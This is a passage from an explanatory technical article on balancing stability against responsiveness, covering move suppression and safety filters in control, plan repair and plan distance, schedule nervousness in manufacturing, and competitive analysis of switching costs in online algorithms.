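The relaxed weight looks best here, but one bad reading of 60 would also send the input to 58. The hard limit would hold that error to 3 points but would not reduce the small flicker. Garcia and Morshedi write that limits on individual moves are usually necessary in practice, and their controller enforces them alongside move suppression.

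The weight can also depend on the direction of the move. If excess heat is the danger, the weight could be 4 for opening the fuel valve and 0.25 for closing it. In the first step, the valve would make 80 per cent of a closing move but 20 per cent of an opening move. Under the same random flicker, its average position would be 49.4 instead of 50, because it follows the low readings more closely than the high ones.

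Some researchers retune the weights continuously while the plant runs. Gous warns that this could make a controller too aggressive when its main inputs have reached their limits. The controller must then rely on inputs with weaker effects, for which the models are often poor. Upper and lower bounds on the weights reduce the risk, but an engineer has to guess those too.

### Safety filters that chatter

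In robotics, a penalty on moves can interfere with motion that was already safe. A predictive safety filter uses a model to check whether the robot can stay within its limits after applying another controller's proposed input. If it can't, the filter changes the input as little as possible. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing safety filters are all-or-nothing and intervene only once a safety margin falls to a threshold. If the controller keeps heading for the limit, the filter repeatedly pushes the robot back and then stops intervening.

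In 2021, researchers added move suppression to the filter of a miniature racing car. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, object that such a filter also alters rapid movements that break no limit. They blame the chattering on the filter's objective, which counts only the correction at the next step. A filter can therefore let a drone fly right up to a boundary, because the hard correction that follows isn't yet part of the cost. Their filter simulates the controller $M$ steps ahead and minimizes

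$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^{\,j}\, \big\| \pi(x_{t+j|t}) - u_{t+j|t} \big\|^2,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the input that the controller would propose in state $x$.

They tested it on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, whose controller tried to fly 1.5 metres to either side although the filter had to keep it within 0.75. Each filter flew five trials of 497 steps. The second column measures how fast the input changed over a whole trial:

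| Filter | Change in input (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.3 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step with move suppression | 15.9 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Two steps | 23.2 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.7 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.2 | 0.30 | 194 |

Near the boundary, the drone's swing shrank from 16.3 cm with the one-step filter to 3.6 cm with the ten-step filter. Looking only two steps ahead reduced the swing less than move suppression did. The ten-step filter intervened more than twice as often as the one-step filter, though more gently, and in simulation it took about 60 per cent longer to compute.

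The flights covered one path and one conventional controller, so they give little evidence about learned ones. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, which included learned controllers, move suppression smoothed the input about as well as looking ahead, but it needed more corrections. It also pulled the cart well off a fast but safe path that the other filters did not change. To look ahead, the multi-step method has to query the controller about future states, so it can't be used in this form with a human pilot.

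*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) extends the same idea beyond a fixed number of steps. Its filter learns to estimate the total penalty for future interventions and may correct an input that is still allowed. If the learned condition conflicts with the safety limits, the filter can relax the condition but not the limits.

Smoothing the signals instead of penalising control moves can be dangerous. In tests reported in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), an extra filter on the measurements removed all chattering, but every run was unsafe and the system went 176 metres past the boundary on average. The safety condition could restrict the input only through the input's immediate effect on a computed rate of change, and the extra filter delayed that effect. With a wider safety buffer and no extra filter, every run was safe but the control chattered severely.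 The paper's own method, which builds the smoothing into the safety condition, gave smooth control, but one version with a slower filter braked late and was safe in only 92 per cent of runs.

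## Plan repair and frozen schedules

A valve can open by half a point, so a controller can charge for the size of each change. A plan made of separate actions, such as driving to a shop and unloading a parcel, has no half-steps, but a planner can still count the actions that differ. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, used this count to compare ways of replacing a plan that has failed. The *plan distance* between an old plan $\pi$ and a new plan $\pi'$ is the number of actions dropped plus the number added:

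$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|.$$

If an action occurs several times in a plan, each occurrence counts. The order of the actions doesn't matter. A smaller distance means the new plan is more stable.

Consider a van that leaves shop 1 at 10:00 and still has to serve shops 2 and 3 and return to the depot. Each of the three drives takes ten minutes, and unloading takes no time. Then the road from shop 1 to shop 2 closes. The planner can replan from scratch and take the quickest route, or it can *repair* the old plan by replacing only the part that no longer works:

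| Plan | Actions | Dropped | Added | Distance | Back at depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | drive 1–2, unload, drive 2–3, unload, drive 3–depot | – | – | – | 10:30 |
| Replanned | drive 1–3, unload, drive 3–2, unload, drive 2–depot | 3 | 3 | 6 | 10:34 |
| Repaired | drive 1–ring road, drive ring road–2, unload, drive 2–3, unload, drive 3–depot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10:40 |

The repair halves the plan distance but gets the van back six minutes later. Under the replanned schedule, the van also visits the shops in the opposite order, which the plan distance does not count directly. Patrón and Birch proposed an alternative measure, plan proximity, which compares both the plans as sequences and the states they should lead to.

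### Finding the nearest plan

Fox and colleagues gave two main reasons to prefer stable plans. People watching a plan being carried out have less to take in if most of it stays the same, and the machinery carrying it out is under less strain. Later studies have measured how plan stability affects human co-workers. For their experiment, Fox and colleagues adapted the existing planner LPG to modify the old plan to suit the new situation. Its repaired plans were more stable than plans made from scratch, and it could also find them more efficiently.

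Repair is not always faster than replanning. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler showed in 1995 that, in the worst case, modifying an old plan is no easier than making a new one. A repair of this kind also doesn't necessarily produce the working plan closest to the old one.

Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, found a way to guarantee the nearest plan. They translate the repair into an ordinary planning problem in which a plan's cost equals its distance from the old plan:

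1. Reusing an old action is free, up to the number of times the old plan contains it.
2. Every other action costs 1.
3. Once the new plan is complete, the planner pays 1 for each old action it has not used.

The repaired van plan, for example, has a total cost of 3, with 2 for the two drives along the ring road and 1 for the abandoned drive. Any planner that minimizes total cost will now find the most stable plan.

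Saetti and Scala tested the translation on 666 problems, which they made by taking problems from a 2018 planning competition and carrying out one, two or five random actions before running the planner. On the 318 problems for planners that guarantee an optimal plan, a simple unguided search solved 189 with the translation and 118 from scratch, but Delfi1, the competition's winner, solved 229 with the translation and 243 from scratch. The method works best after small disturbances. The simple search solved 74 of 106 problems after one random action, but only 49 after five.

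These planners' repairs were also much closer to the old plans. In a domain based on the card game Spider, the average distance with the simple search fell from 64 to 1.7. Planners that settle for any reasonably good plan gave less consistent results. In Termes, where a robot builds towers out of blocks, one such planner's plans averaged a distance of 1,160 with the translation and 605 without it. Saetti and Scala suspect that very long old plans give the search no useful guidance.

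The translation replaces the actions' original costs, so the most stable repair can be slow, expensive, or even pointless. For example, if shop 3 cancels its order before any road closes, the old plan still achieves all the remaining goals and has a distance of zero. Skipping shop 3 would mean dropping three actions and adding one, so the planner sends the van there anyway. A planner could instead minimize a weighted sum of cost and distance, but somebody would have to choose the weight.

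### Repairing a hierarchy

Many planners work from the top down. They break a task such as delivering a parcel into smaller tasks, using recipes called methods, until only actions remain. If an action fails, the planner may need to replace only one branch of this tree. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, examined three algorithms for such repairs and proved that they define a repair in three different ways:

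- *SHOPFixer* keeps a record of which steps depend on which earlier ones. It uses the record to find the first step that the disturbance will break, and replans the part of the tree around it.
- *IPyHOPPER* replans the smallest branch that contains the failed action and simulates the rest of the plan. If nothing in that branch works, it moves up the tree.
- *Rewrite* looks for a complete new plan that begins with exactly the actions already carried out. It makes no attempt to keep the rest similar.

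Suppose a courier has two methods for delivering a parcel. The first is to walk to the front door, ring and hand over the parcel. The second is to walk to the side door, knock and hand it over. If nobody answers the bell, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can switch to the second method, but Rewrite can't, because no single method produces a ring at the front door followed by a knock at the side door.

Unlike IPyHOPPER, SHOPFixer checks that the conditions for choosing a method hold when the method begins. For example, the courier may be allowed to use a parcel locker only when the shop is shut. If the shop unexpectedly opens, IPyHOPPER can keep the locker in the plan because the courier can still open it, but SHOPFixer looks for another way to deliver. Zaidins and colleagues proved that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, while Rewrite finds some that neither of the others can.

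In tests on three standard planning domains, Rewrite was often the slowest because it rebuilds so much of the plan. SHOPFixer's records helped on larger problems, and IPyHOPPER's simpler approach could be faster on small ones. The speed ranking is less certain than the theorems because Zaidins and colleagues include developers of SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, and they had to write their own version of Rewrite.

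### Similar plans and broken promises

Suppose another driver is due to take over the van at the depot at 10:35. The repaired plan, at distance 3, brings the van back too late, while the replanned one, at distance 6, brings it back in time. If the closed road will reopen at 10:15, the van can also wait and then follow the old plan. The distance is then zero because the measure ignores timing, but the van returns even later, at 10:45. The ranking changes if the promise is instead to a customer at shop 2 who has to leave at 10:21. The parcel arrives in time under the repaired plan, at 10:20, but too late under the replanned one, at 10:22.

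William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued in 2005 that replanning should protect commitments like these. A commitment may be something that other agents expect, a limit on time or money, or a part of the plan that the agent has already spent resources setting up. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014), Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati tested whether a new plan that stays similar to the old one also keeps the old one's commitments. They generated 48 problems in a simulated warehouse where packages fall off vehicles and vehicles break down. The same planner replanned in three ways: without any constraint from the old plan, with a penalty for each old action it dropped, and with a penalty for each commitment it broke.

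Each version did best by its own measure. The plans that kept the most old actions generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made from scratch. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest that the few actions that had to change may have been the ones that created the commitments, and that an action kept in the plan may no longer have the same effect once the world has changed. However, the tests included no other agents, and the researchers counted facts such as "this package is on that transport" as commitments of equal weight, so the results don't show how much harm a broken commitment would do.

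They also found that keeping the new plan similar to the old one took far longer than replanning from scratch, whereas Fox and colleagues had found repair more efficient. Fox's planner, LPG, adapted the old plan directly, while the warehouse planner started a new search and had to satisfy extra goals. Similarity therefore does not save time by itself, though an old plan can be a good starting point for the search.

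Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, studied how one agent's replanning affects another agent that relies on its plan. In their example, agent A announces that it will drive a van to a city by time 500. Agent B plans to use the van to reach a village where trucks cannot go. Then A loses its driver, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. A new driver can take a truck that is already there, or walk to the van and fetch it. The truck plan has a distance of 10 from A's old plan and the van plan has a distance of 14, so a planner that minimizes plan distance chooses the truck. B loses 368 units of time as a result. Fetching the van would have delayed A's delivery by only 88 units compared with the truck.

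Their own measure compares the objects the plans use. It pairs each new action with the most similar old one. The pair scores 1 for each object in common, one half for an object replaced by another of the same type, and 1 if both are the same kind of action. Dividing the score by the number of distinct items in the two actions and subtracting the result from 1 gives a distance between 0 and 1. For example, loading the same package with the same driver at the same place, but onto a different truck, gives $1 - 4.5/6 = 0.25$. The average over all the new actions is 0.40 for the van plan and 0.57 for the truck plan, so the van plan is closer to the old plan by this measure.

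Babli and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of three simulated settings. In each cell below, the first number is A's average delay and the second is B's:

| Setting | Replanning | Repair by action distance | Repair by objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 35, 416 | 54, 746 | 134, 95 |
| Mars rovers sharing tools | 2, 14 | 2, 16 | 6, 2 |
| Robots sharing keys | 20, 333 | 20, 333 | 65, 0 |

Preserving objects lengthened A's plans but saved B more time than A lost. In the delivery setting, B's plan failed in 7 of 20 trials when A preserved objects, compared with 17 under replanning and 16 under repair by action distance. In the rover setting, B's plan failed in 12 trials under every method, but B could usually recover without delay when A had preserved objects.

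These settings let one agent disrupt the other by design, and each method used a different planner, which may account for some of the difference. When nobody depended on the old plan, A's extra time was wasted.

Their planner also isn't told what matters, so it treats every object in the old plan as something another agent might need. This would not protect the 10:35 handover, because all three plans return the same van. The planner of Talamadupula and colleagues could protect it, but only if someone had told it about the second driver.

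### Schedule nervousness

Factories have the same problem on a larger scale. A master schedule sets how many finished products to make each week, and a bill of materials lists the parts for each product. Software works backwards from the schedule to decide when to order or make each part. If the schedule keeps changing, the orders based on it keep changing too. Production planners call this *schedule nervousness*.

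For example, a firm makes trolleys with four wheels each. Setting up the assembly line costs 80 each time, and keeping a finished trolley in stock costs 1 a week. In week 1 the firm expects to sell 40, 50, 30 and 21 trolleys in weeks 4 to 7. The cheapest schedule is to assemble 90 in week 4 and 51 in week 6, at a cost of 231. Then the forecast for week 7 falls from 21 to 19. Assembling in weeks 4 and 6 would now cost 229, but assembling 40 in week 4 and 99 in week 5 costs 228, so the software changes the schedule to save 1.

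| | Lot for week 4 | Lot for week 5 | Lot for week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolleys, old schedule | 90 | 0 | 51 |
| Trolleys, new schedule | 40 | 99 | 0 |
| Change in wheels needed | −200 | +396 | −204 |

The firm needs only 8 fewer wheels in total, but the weekly requirements have changed by 800. If wheels take two weeks to make and each needs a tyre that takes a week to arrive, the tyres for the first lot have to be ordered in week 1. A drop of two trolleys in the forecast for week 7 has therefore cut this week's tyre order from 360 to 160. If the wheel maker also groups its work into large lots, the swing may become even larger further down the chain.

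Counting actions is a poor measure of this disruption. If each lot is an action, the new schedule has a distance of 4 from the old one. Reducing the second lot from 51 to 49 would give a distance of 2, though hardly anyone would notice the change. In *On the comparison of plans*, Geiger (2010) proposes an instability measure for machine scheduling and argues that any definition of stability has to suit the situation and the decision maker's needs.

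A common remedy is to freeze the near part of the master schedule, so that new forecasts can change only the later weeks. The price depends on how much of the schedule is frozen, which V. Sridharan, William Berry and V. Udayabhanu studied in simulations in 1987. The trolley firm can illustrate the trade-off. The table compares the small change above with a surge in which customers want 60 more trolleys in week 5. Each trolley delivered late costs the firm 5 a week, and the totals leave out the cost of altering orders for parts:

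| Rule | Cost if week 7 falls by 2 | Cost if week 5 rises by 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 228 | 232 |
| Week 4 frozen | 229 | 282 |
| Weeks 4 and 5 frozen | 229 | 531 |

Freezing week 4 is enough to prevent the nervous response, and it costs 1. Freezing week 5 as well gives no further protection against the small change, but in the surge it leaves 60 customers waiting for a week. Like a dwell time, a freeze blocks large changes as well as small ones. The firm could allow exceptions for large orders, but the tyre supplier could no longer treat the frozen weeks as certain.

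## Switching costs and competitive analysis

The trolley firm's software rearranged its lots to save 1 because its objective left out the trouble of altering the tyre order. Suppose the firm adds a charge of 20 for changing the week 4 lot. When the forecast for week 7 falls by two trolleys, the new schedule costs 228 + 20 = 248 and the old one costs 229, so the software keeps the old one. When customers want 60 more trolleys in week 5, changing the week 4 lot brings the cost to 232 + 20 = 252, compared with 282 for keeping it, so the software changes it. The charge prevents changes that save less than 20 but allows those that save more, whereas freezing the week 4 lot would prevent both.

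The firm could do this calculation because it had a forecast for every week that mattered. Many agents have to decide whether to switch without knowing how long the other plan will stay better. Computer scientists have worked out how much these agents can lose by guessing wrong.

### A band that follows from the cost

Let a switch between plans A and B cost $K$ in either direction. Let $C_A$ be the lowest total cost from now on if the agent uses plan A in this period, including any later switches, and define $C_B$ in the same way. An agent that is already using A pays $C_A$ if it stays and $K + C_B$ if it switches, so it should switch only if

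$$C_A - C_B > K.$$

An agent using B should switch to A only if $C_B - C_A > K$. When the difference lies between $-K$ and $K$, an agent using A and an agent using B should each keep their current plan, even though they face the same future. This is hysteresis, and its band of width $2K$ follows from the optimization without an added margin. If the switching cost depends on the direction, the width of the band is the sum of the two costs.

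This margin covers the price of changing, whereas a margin against noise covers errors in the estimate of $C_A - C_B$. (The time spent thinking about the switch is a further cost, which $K$ leaves out.)

### Waiting until the costs are even

Suppose a switch costs 10 and the incumbent plan costs 1 more per period than the alternative for an unknown number of periods $n$. In hindsight, the best choice is to stay if $n$ is below 10 and to switch at once if $n$ is above 10, for a cost of $\min(n, 10)$.

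The break-even rule is to stay until the accumulated extra cost of staying equals the cost of switching, and then switch. Suppose switching costs 10 and staying costs an extra 1 per period. If the gap closes within 10 periods, staying was the best choice. In the worst case, the gap closes just after the switch, and the agent's total cost is 20, when the best cost in hindsight was 10. The *competitive ratio* of a rule is the worst-case ratio of its cost to the best cost in hindsight, so here it is 2. An agent that switched after 5 periods could incur a cost of 15 when the best was 5, and one that switched after 20 could incur 30 when the best was 10, so both rules have a ratio of 3.

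This is the rent-or-buy, or ski-rental, problem. No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, but an agent that picks its waiting time at random can lower the expected ratio to $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. It draws a time between 0 and 10 periods, with later times more likely and a mean of 5.8 periods. The lower ratio holds only if whoever decides when the gap closes can't see the draw.

### When the advantage can reverse

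The break-even rule assumes that the agent switches once and is finished. If plan A can become the better one again, the agent may have to pay for the return journey too. Imagine an opponent who charges 1 per period to whichever plan the agent is using and nothing to the other. An agent that always waits the same time before switching then goes back and forth forever:

| Periods before each switch | Agent's cost per switch | Best cost in hindsight | Ratio |
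|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

In the first row, the best choice in hindsight is to keep one plan throughout, which costs 10 for every two switches the agent makes. The agent should now wait until the incumbent plan has cost 20 more than the other, which is the full width of the band. More exactly, it should keep a tally that rises with the incumbent's extra cost, falls when the other plan costs more, and never goes below zero. It switches when the tally reaches $2K$ and then resets the tally to zero.

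No deterministic rule can achieve a competitive ratio below 3 against this opponent. The proof compares the agent with three schedules: always A, always B, and always the plan the agent isn't using. Each period's charge falls on exactly one of the first two schedules, while the third avoids every charge but switches whenever the agent does. Apart from startup costs, the three schedules' costs add up to the agent's cost, so the lowest is at most a third of it.

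Allan Borodin, Nathan Linial and Michael Saks introduced the general problem, which they called a *metrical task system*. Each task has a cost in each of $N$ states, and the agent sees these costs before choosing where to carry out the task. Moving between two states costs the distance between them, which must be the same in both directions and no longer than any detour through other states. *The generalized work function algorithm is competitive for the generalized 2-server problem* (2011) reports their proof that the best possible ratio for a deterministic rule is exactly $2N-1$, whatever the distances, which gives 3 for two states and 199 for a hundred.

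A ratio of 199 is a very weak guarantee. It is this high because tasks can have any costs and the opponent can predict every move. If a task can only permit a state or forbid it, the ratio falls to $N-1$. Randomizing helps much more. *Metrical Task Systems with Online Machine Learned Advice* (2020) describes a method from 1987 for states that are all equally far apart. The agent stays in a state until the task costs there add up to the cost of a move, then jumps to a random state that hasn't yet reached this limit. When $k$ states remain below the limit, the agent has a $1/k$ chance of being in the next one to reach it. The expected number of moves before every state has reached the limit is therefore $1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1N$, which is about 5.2 for a hundred states. By then any schedule must have incurred at least the cost of one move. Each of the agent's moves adds that cost,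 and the task costs before it add at most the same amount, so the ratio is at most about 10.

### Quantities that can change a little

Structure in the costs also helps. In *online convex optimization with switching costs*, the agent chooses a point $x_t$ in each period and pays

$$\sum_t \Big( c_t(x_t) + K\,\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert \Big),$$

where each $c_t$ is convex, so that costs curve upwards and have no separate valleys. Lin, Wierman and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic right-sizing for power-proportional data centers*, used a model of this kind to decide how many servers to keep running. A server that is switched on uses power even when it is nearly idle, but waking one costs energy, delay and wear.

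Their controller computes two bounds from the record so far. The lower bound is the number of servers that would now be running in the best schedule up to the present if switching servers on cost money but switching them off were free. The upper bound is the number if switching off cost money but switching on were free. The controller changes nothing while the number of running servers is between the bounds, and otherwise makes the smallest change that brings it back. This creates a dead zone like that of an absolute penalty on moves, except that its edges are set by the costs and shift with the load.

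Suppose the load requires 100 servers and then only 60. Running a server costs 1 per ten-minute slot, and switching one off and on again costs 6. The lower bound falls to 60 at once, but the upper bound stays at 100 until six slots have passed. The controller therefore keeps the 40 spare servers on for an hour and then shuts them down, as the break-even rule prescribes.

Lin and colleagues proved that this controller never costs more than three times the best schedule in hindsight, whatever the price of switching. The bound itself is more informative than the ratio:

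$$\text{cost} \le \text{best cost} + 2 \times (\text{switching part of the best cost}).$$

If switching makes up 5 per cent of the best schedule's cost, the controller's cost is at most 10 per cent higher than that schedule's. In one dimension, a more elaborate algorithm lowers the ratio from 3 to 2. *Online Optimization with Feedback Delay and Nonlinear Switching Cost* (2021) cites this algorithm, which Nikhil Bansal and colleagues published in 2015. A later proof showed that 2 is the lowest possible ratio.

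An agent that sets many quantities at once is worse off. Suppose it sets $d$ quantities, all starting at zero, and its switching cost is the straight-line distance it moves. In each round, an opponent fixes one more quantity at $+1$ or $-1$, whichever is further from its present value. The agent has to move at least 1 in every round, or at least $d$ in total. An agent that knew all the signs in advance would move straight to the final point, a distance of $\sqrt d$. The competitive ratio is therefore at least $\sqrt d$, or 10 for a hundred quantities.

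This opponent relies on costs that are flat in most directions, so the agent can't tell early on where to go. If every $c_t$ instead rises at least quadratically away from its lowest point, with curvature $m$, *An Online Algorithm for Smoothed Regression and LQR Control* (2018) gives an algorithm with a ratio of $3 + O(1/m)$ in any number of dimensions. The guarantee weakens as $m$ approaches zero.

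### When a longer forecast doesn't help

Many agents have some forecast, and the obvious way to use one is receding-horizon control. For the servers, Lin and colleagues report that a controller which sees the current slot and the next $w$ has a ratio of at most

$$1 + \frac{K}{(w+1)\,e},$$

where $e$ is the lowest cost of running a server for one slot. With $K = 6$ and $e = 1$ this is 7 without a forecast, 3 for two slots ahead and 2 for five. The ratio tends to 1 as the forecast lengthens. The lazy controller's worst-case ratio stays at 3 however far it can see, though for any particular load its cost eventually falls to the optimum.

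With several kinds of resource, receding-horizon control loses this property. For example, a firm might rent one depot at a time for about 1 a day and pay 10 to move. A new depot opens every day and closes after ten days. Each is very slightly cheaper than the last, by amounts that shrink rapidly. The firm has a perfect ten-day forecast and replans every morning. Its current depot, which opened yesterday, will close on the last day of the forecast, so the firm must move within ten days. Today's new depot is slightly cheaper and will stay open for the whole forecast, so the best plan is to move today. Tomorrow the firm will be in the same position and will move again.

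The firm replans every morning and pays 11 a day, although a firm that moved every ten days would pay only 2. Each plan contains one move, justified by the nine days without a move that follow, but the firm carries out only the move and discards the rest of the plan. A longer forecast doesn't protect the firm, because the opponent can lengthen the leases to match. With 100-day leases and a 100-day forecast, the firm still moves daily and pays 11 a day, while a firm that stayed put would pay 1.1.

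Following each plan for longer repairs this. *Fixed horizon control* plans for the whole window, carries out the full plan, and only then plans again. In each window it could have copied the best schedule in hindsight after at most one extra switch, so its excess cost is at most one switch per window. But if the windows end on unlucky days, the extra switch may come at a bad time in every window. *Online algorithms for geographical load balancing* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2012), a study of data centres in several places, addresses this by running one such planner for each possible starting day and averaging their decisions. This *averaging fixed horizon control* brings the competitive ratio down towards 1 in any number of dimensions as the forecast lengthens. A firm choosing which depot to rent can't average the planners' choices, but it can pick one planner at random and get the same guarantee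 in expectation.

*Online Optimization with Predictions and Non-convex Losses* (2019) notes that the algorithms designed to exploit forecasts had no competitive guarantee without them.

Replanning at every step does well in other problems. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) shows that plain MPC is nearly optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs and exact forecasts of the disturbances. It needs a forecast whose length grows only with $\log T$ to keep its total loss against hindsight below a constant over $T$ steps. Under a quadratic cost, small corrections add very little cost, and the value of seeing one step further ahead falls exponentially as the forecast gets longer. The depot firm has neither advantage, since every move costs 10 however little it gains.

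### How long to follow a forecast that may be wrong

Following a plan for longer saves switches but uses older forecasts. Chen, Comden and colleagues, in *Using Predictions in Online Optimization*, made this trade-off explicit in 2016. Their *committed horizon control* plans $w$ steps ahead, follows each plan for $v$ steps, and averages $v$ staggered planners. Setting $v = 1$ gives receding-horizon control, and $v = w$ gives the averaging method. If the cost changes by at most $G$ for each unit of forecast error, the expected excess cost per step over the best schedule in hindsight is at most

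$$\frac{2KD}{v} + \frac{2G}{v}\sum_{j=1}^{v} \varepsilon_j,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions and $\varepsilon_j$ is the typical error of a forecast $j$ steps ahead.

The first term always falls as $v$ grows. What happens to the second depends on how the errors build up. If a forecast ten steps ahead is no worse than a forecast one step ahead, the second term is constant and the agent should follow the plan to the end of the window. Surprisingly, this holds however large the errors are, because replanning sooner would not bring better forecasts. If errors accumulate so that $\varepsilon_j$ grows like $\sqrt j$, the bound is lowest at roughly

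$$v = \left(\frac{3KD}{G\varepsilon_1}\right)^{2/3}.$$

When a switch across the whole range costs ten times as much as a one-step forecast error, the agent should follow each plan for about ten steps. When the two cost the same, it should follow each plan for two steps, and when a switch costs much less, it should replan at every step. These step counts minimize an upper bound, so the true optimum may differ. In Chen and colleagues' examples, an intermediate $v$ improved on both extremes by more than 50 per cent.

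### Regret, and what an agent can't see

The competitive ratio compares the agent with the best sequence of choices, including all its switches. Researchers in machine learning more often use *regret*, the difference between the agent's cost and that of the best single choice held throughout. Regret is low if it grows more slowly than the number of periods $T$, so that the average regret per period approaches zero.

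An agent can't generally have both low regret and a constant competitive ratio. Against the opponent who always charges the incumbent, the rule with the tally of 20 incurs a cost of 3,000 over 2,000 periods. The better of the two fixed plans costs 1,000, so the regret is 1 per period, however long the run. An agent that switches more reluctantly can avoid this regret, but it does badly when the better plan changes every 1,000 periods. Either fixed plan then costs an average of 0.5 per period, so an agent with that same average cost has no regret, even though switching at the right times would lower the cost to 0.01 per period.

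In *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions*, Chen, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) proved that even a perfect forecast of fixed length doesn't remove the conflict. But if forecast errors are random instead of adversarial, and their correlations decay suitably, the averaging method achieves both aims in expectation with a window of fixed length.

So far the agent has always known how the other plan would have performed. Often it sees only the results of the plan it is using, as when a firm learns how good a supplier is by buying from it. This is called a *bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. To learn about another plan, the agent has to switch to it and incur the switching cost.

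With full information, regret grows like $\sqrt T$ whether or not switches cost anything. A bandit agent also manages $\sqrt T$ when switches are free. When each costs 1, it can divide the time into blocks of length $B$ and keep to one action within each block. It then switches at most $T/B$ times. A standard bandit algorithm makes the choice for each block, and since there are $T/B$ choices with losses of up to $B$ each, its regret is about $B\sqrt{T/B} = \sqrt{TB}$. The total,

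$$\frac{T}{B} + \sqrt{TB},$$

is of order $T^{2/3}$ when $B = T^{1/3}$. Leaving out constants, a million periods give a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000, with blocks of 100 periods.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) showed that no algorithm can guarantee regret much below $T^{2/3}$ when there are switching costs. In the proof, an opponent makes one action better than the rest by a small constant gap $\varepsilon$, but adds the same drifting random amount to the losses of all actions. An agent that stays with one action can't tell whether its losses are rising because the action is bad or because of the drift. It can cancel the drift only by comparing its losses just before and after a switch. The agent needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ switches to find the better action, and if it doesn't look, it loses about $\varepsilon T$. The opponent sets $\varepsilon$ near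 $T^{-1/3}$, which makes both losses about $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also proved that if an algorithm has $\sqrt T$ regret when switching is free, an opponent can force it to switch a number of times almost proportional to $T$.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, claims to have settled the logarithmic factors. For $N$ actions the regret is of order

$$\frac{N^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2 + T/N)}$$

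unless $T$ is so small that the agent might as well not try to learn. Simple blocks are therefore slightly too cautious. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random moments within each block and gives most weight to the losses observed next to a switch, where the comparison is cleanest. The result concerns growth rates, so it doesn't show that the new algorithm would beat simple blocks over a practical number of periods.

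### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Few agents face an opponent who knows their rule and works against every choice. A rule with a good competitive ratio may also perform poorly under ordinary conditions. *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs* (2022) stresses that a lower average cost doesn't imply a lower competitive ratio, or vice versa, and reports both.

One response is to use a forecast without relying on it. For the rent-or-buy problem, Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar proposed a rule of this kind in 2018. In the example with a switching cost of 10, the agent could wait 5 periods if the forecast says that the gap will last at least 10, and 20 periods if the forecast says that it will close sooner:

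| Forecast | What happens | Agent's cost | Best cost in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gap | The gap lasts | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Long gap | The gap closes just after the switch | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Short gap | The gap closes after 6 periods | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Short gap | The gap lasts | 30 | 10 | 3 |

The ratio is at most 1.5 with a good forecast and at most 3 with a bad one, compared with 2 for the agent that ignores forecasts. As the waiting time gets closer to 10, the first bound rises and the second falls. These bounds hold even if the agent doesn't know how reliable the forecast is, but it needs an estimate of that reliability to decide whether to use the forecast.

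Simulations on real demand records suggest that a controller can do much better than its worst-case bound. Lin and colleagues tested theirs on 48 hours of load from eight Hotmail servers and a week of load from a small Microsoft Research data centre, measuring savings against the best constant number of servers, chosen with full knowledge of the load. On the Hotmail record, the best schedule in hindsight saved 8 per cent of the total cost, and the lazy controller saved 5.1 per cent without seeing beyond the current slot. The controller's cost was therefore about 1.03 times that of the best schedule, compared with the theorem's bound of 3. A forecast of about an hour, which is how long a server must sleep to offset the cost of a switch, gave nearly the full saving, and moderate random errors in the forecast did little harm. The saving also depended on how much the load varied. It was 5 to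 10 per cent when they rescaled the record so that the peak was about twice the mean, and they put it at 30 per cent for a peak of three times the mean.

These savings are simulated, and they depend on the switching cost $K$, which Lin and colleagues had to choose. Counting only energy and delay, a switch costs as much as running a server for a few seconds or minutes. Including wear raises this to about an hour, the value they used. Operators said they worried about servers failing to wake up, and including that risk could raise $K$ to many hours. Once $K$ exceeds the length of the quiet periods, switching servers off saves nothing.

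A wrong estimate of $K$ also weakens the break-even rule's guarantee. If the agent uses an estimate $m$ when the true switching cost is $K$, its total cost can be $m + K$ when the best possible was the smaller of the two. An estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of $r$ therefore raises the competitive ratio from 2 to $1 + r$. For example, if the true switching cost is six hours of running time and the controller assumes one, the ratio is 7.

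## Commitment and the decision not to reconsider

An agent that uses a margin or a switching cost still has to compare its plan with the alternatives, which takes time. The corridor robot with hysteresis calculates its distance to both A and B every second, then penalizes A because it is already heading for B. A committed robot heading for B doesn't recalculate the distance to A unless a specified condition occurs, such as a door closing in front of it.

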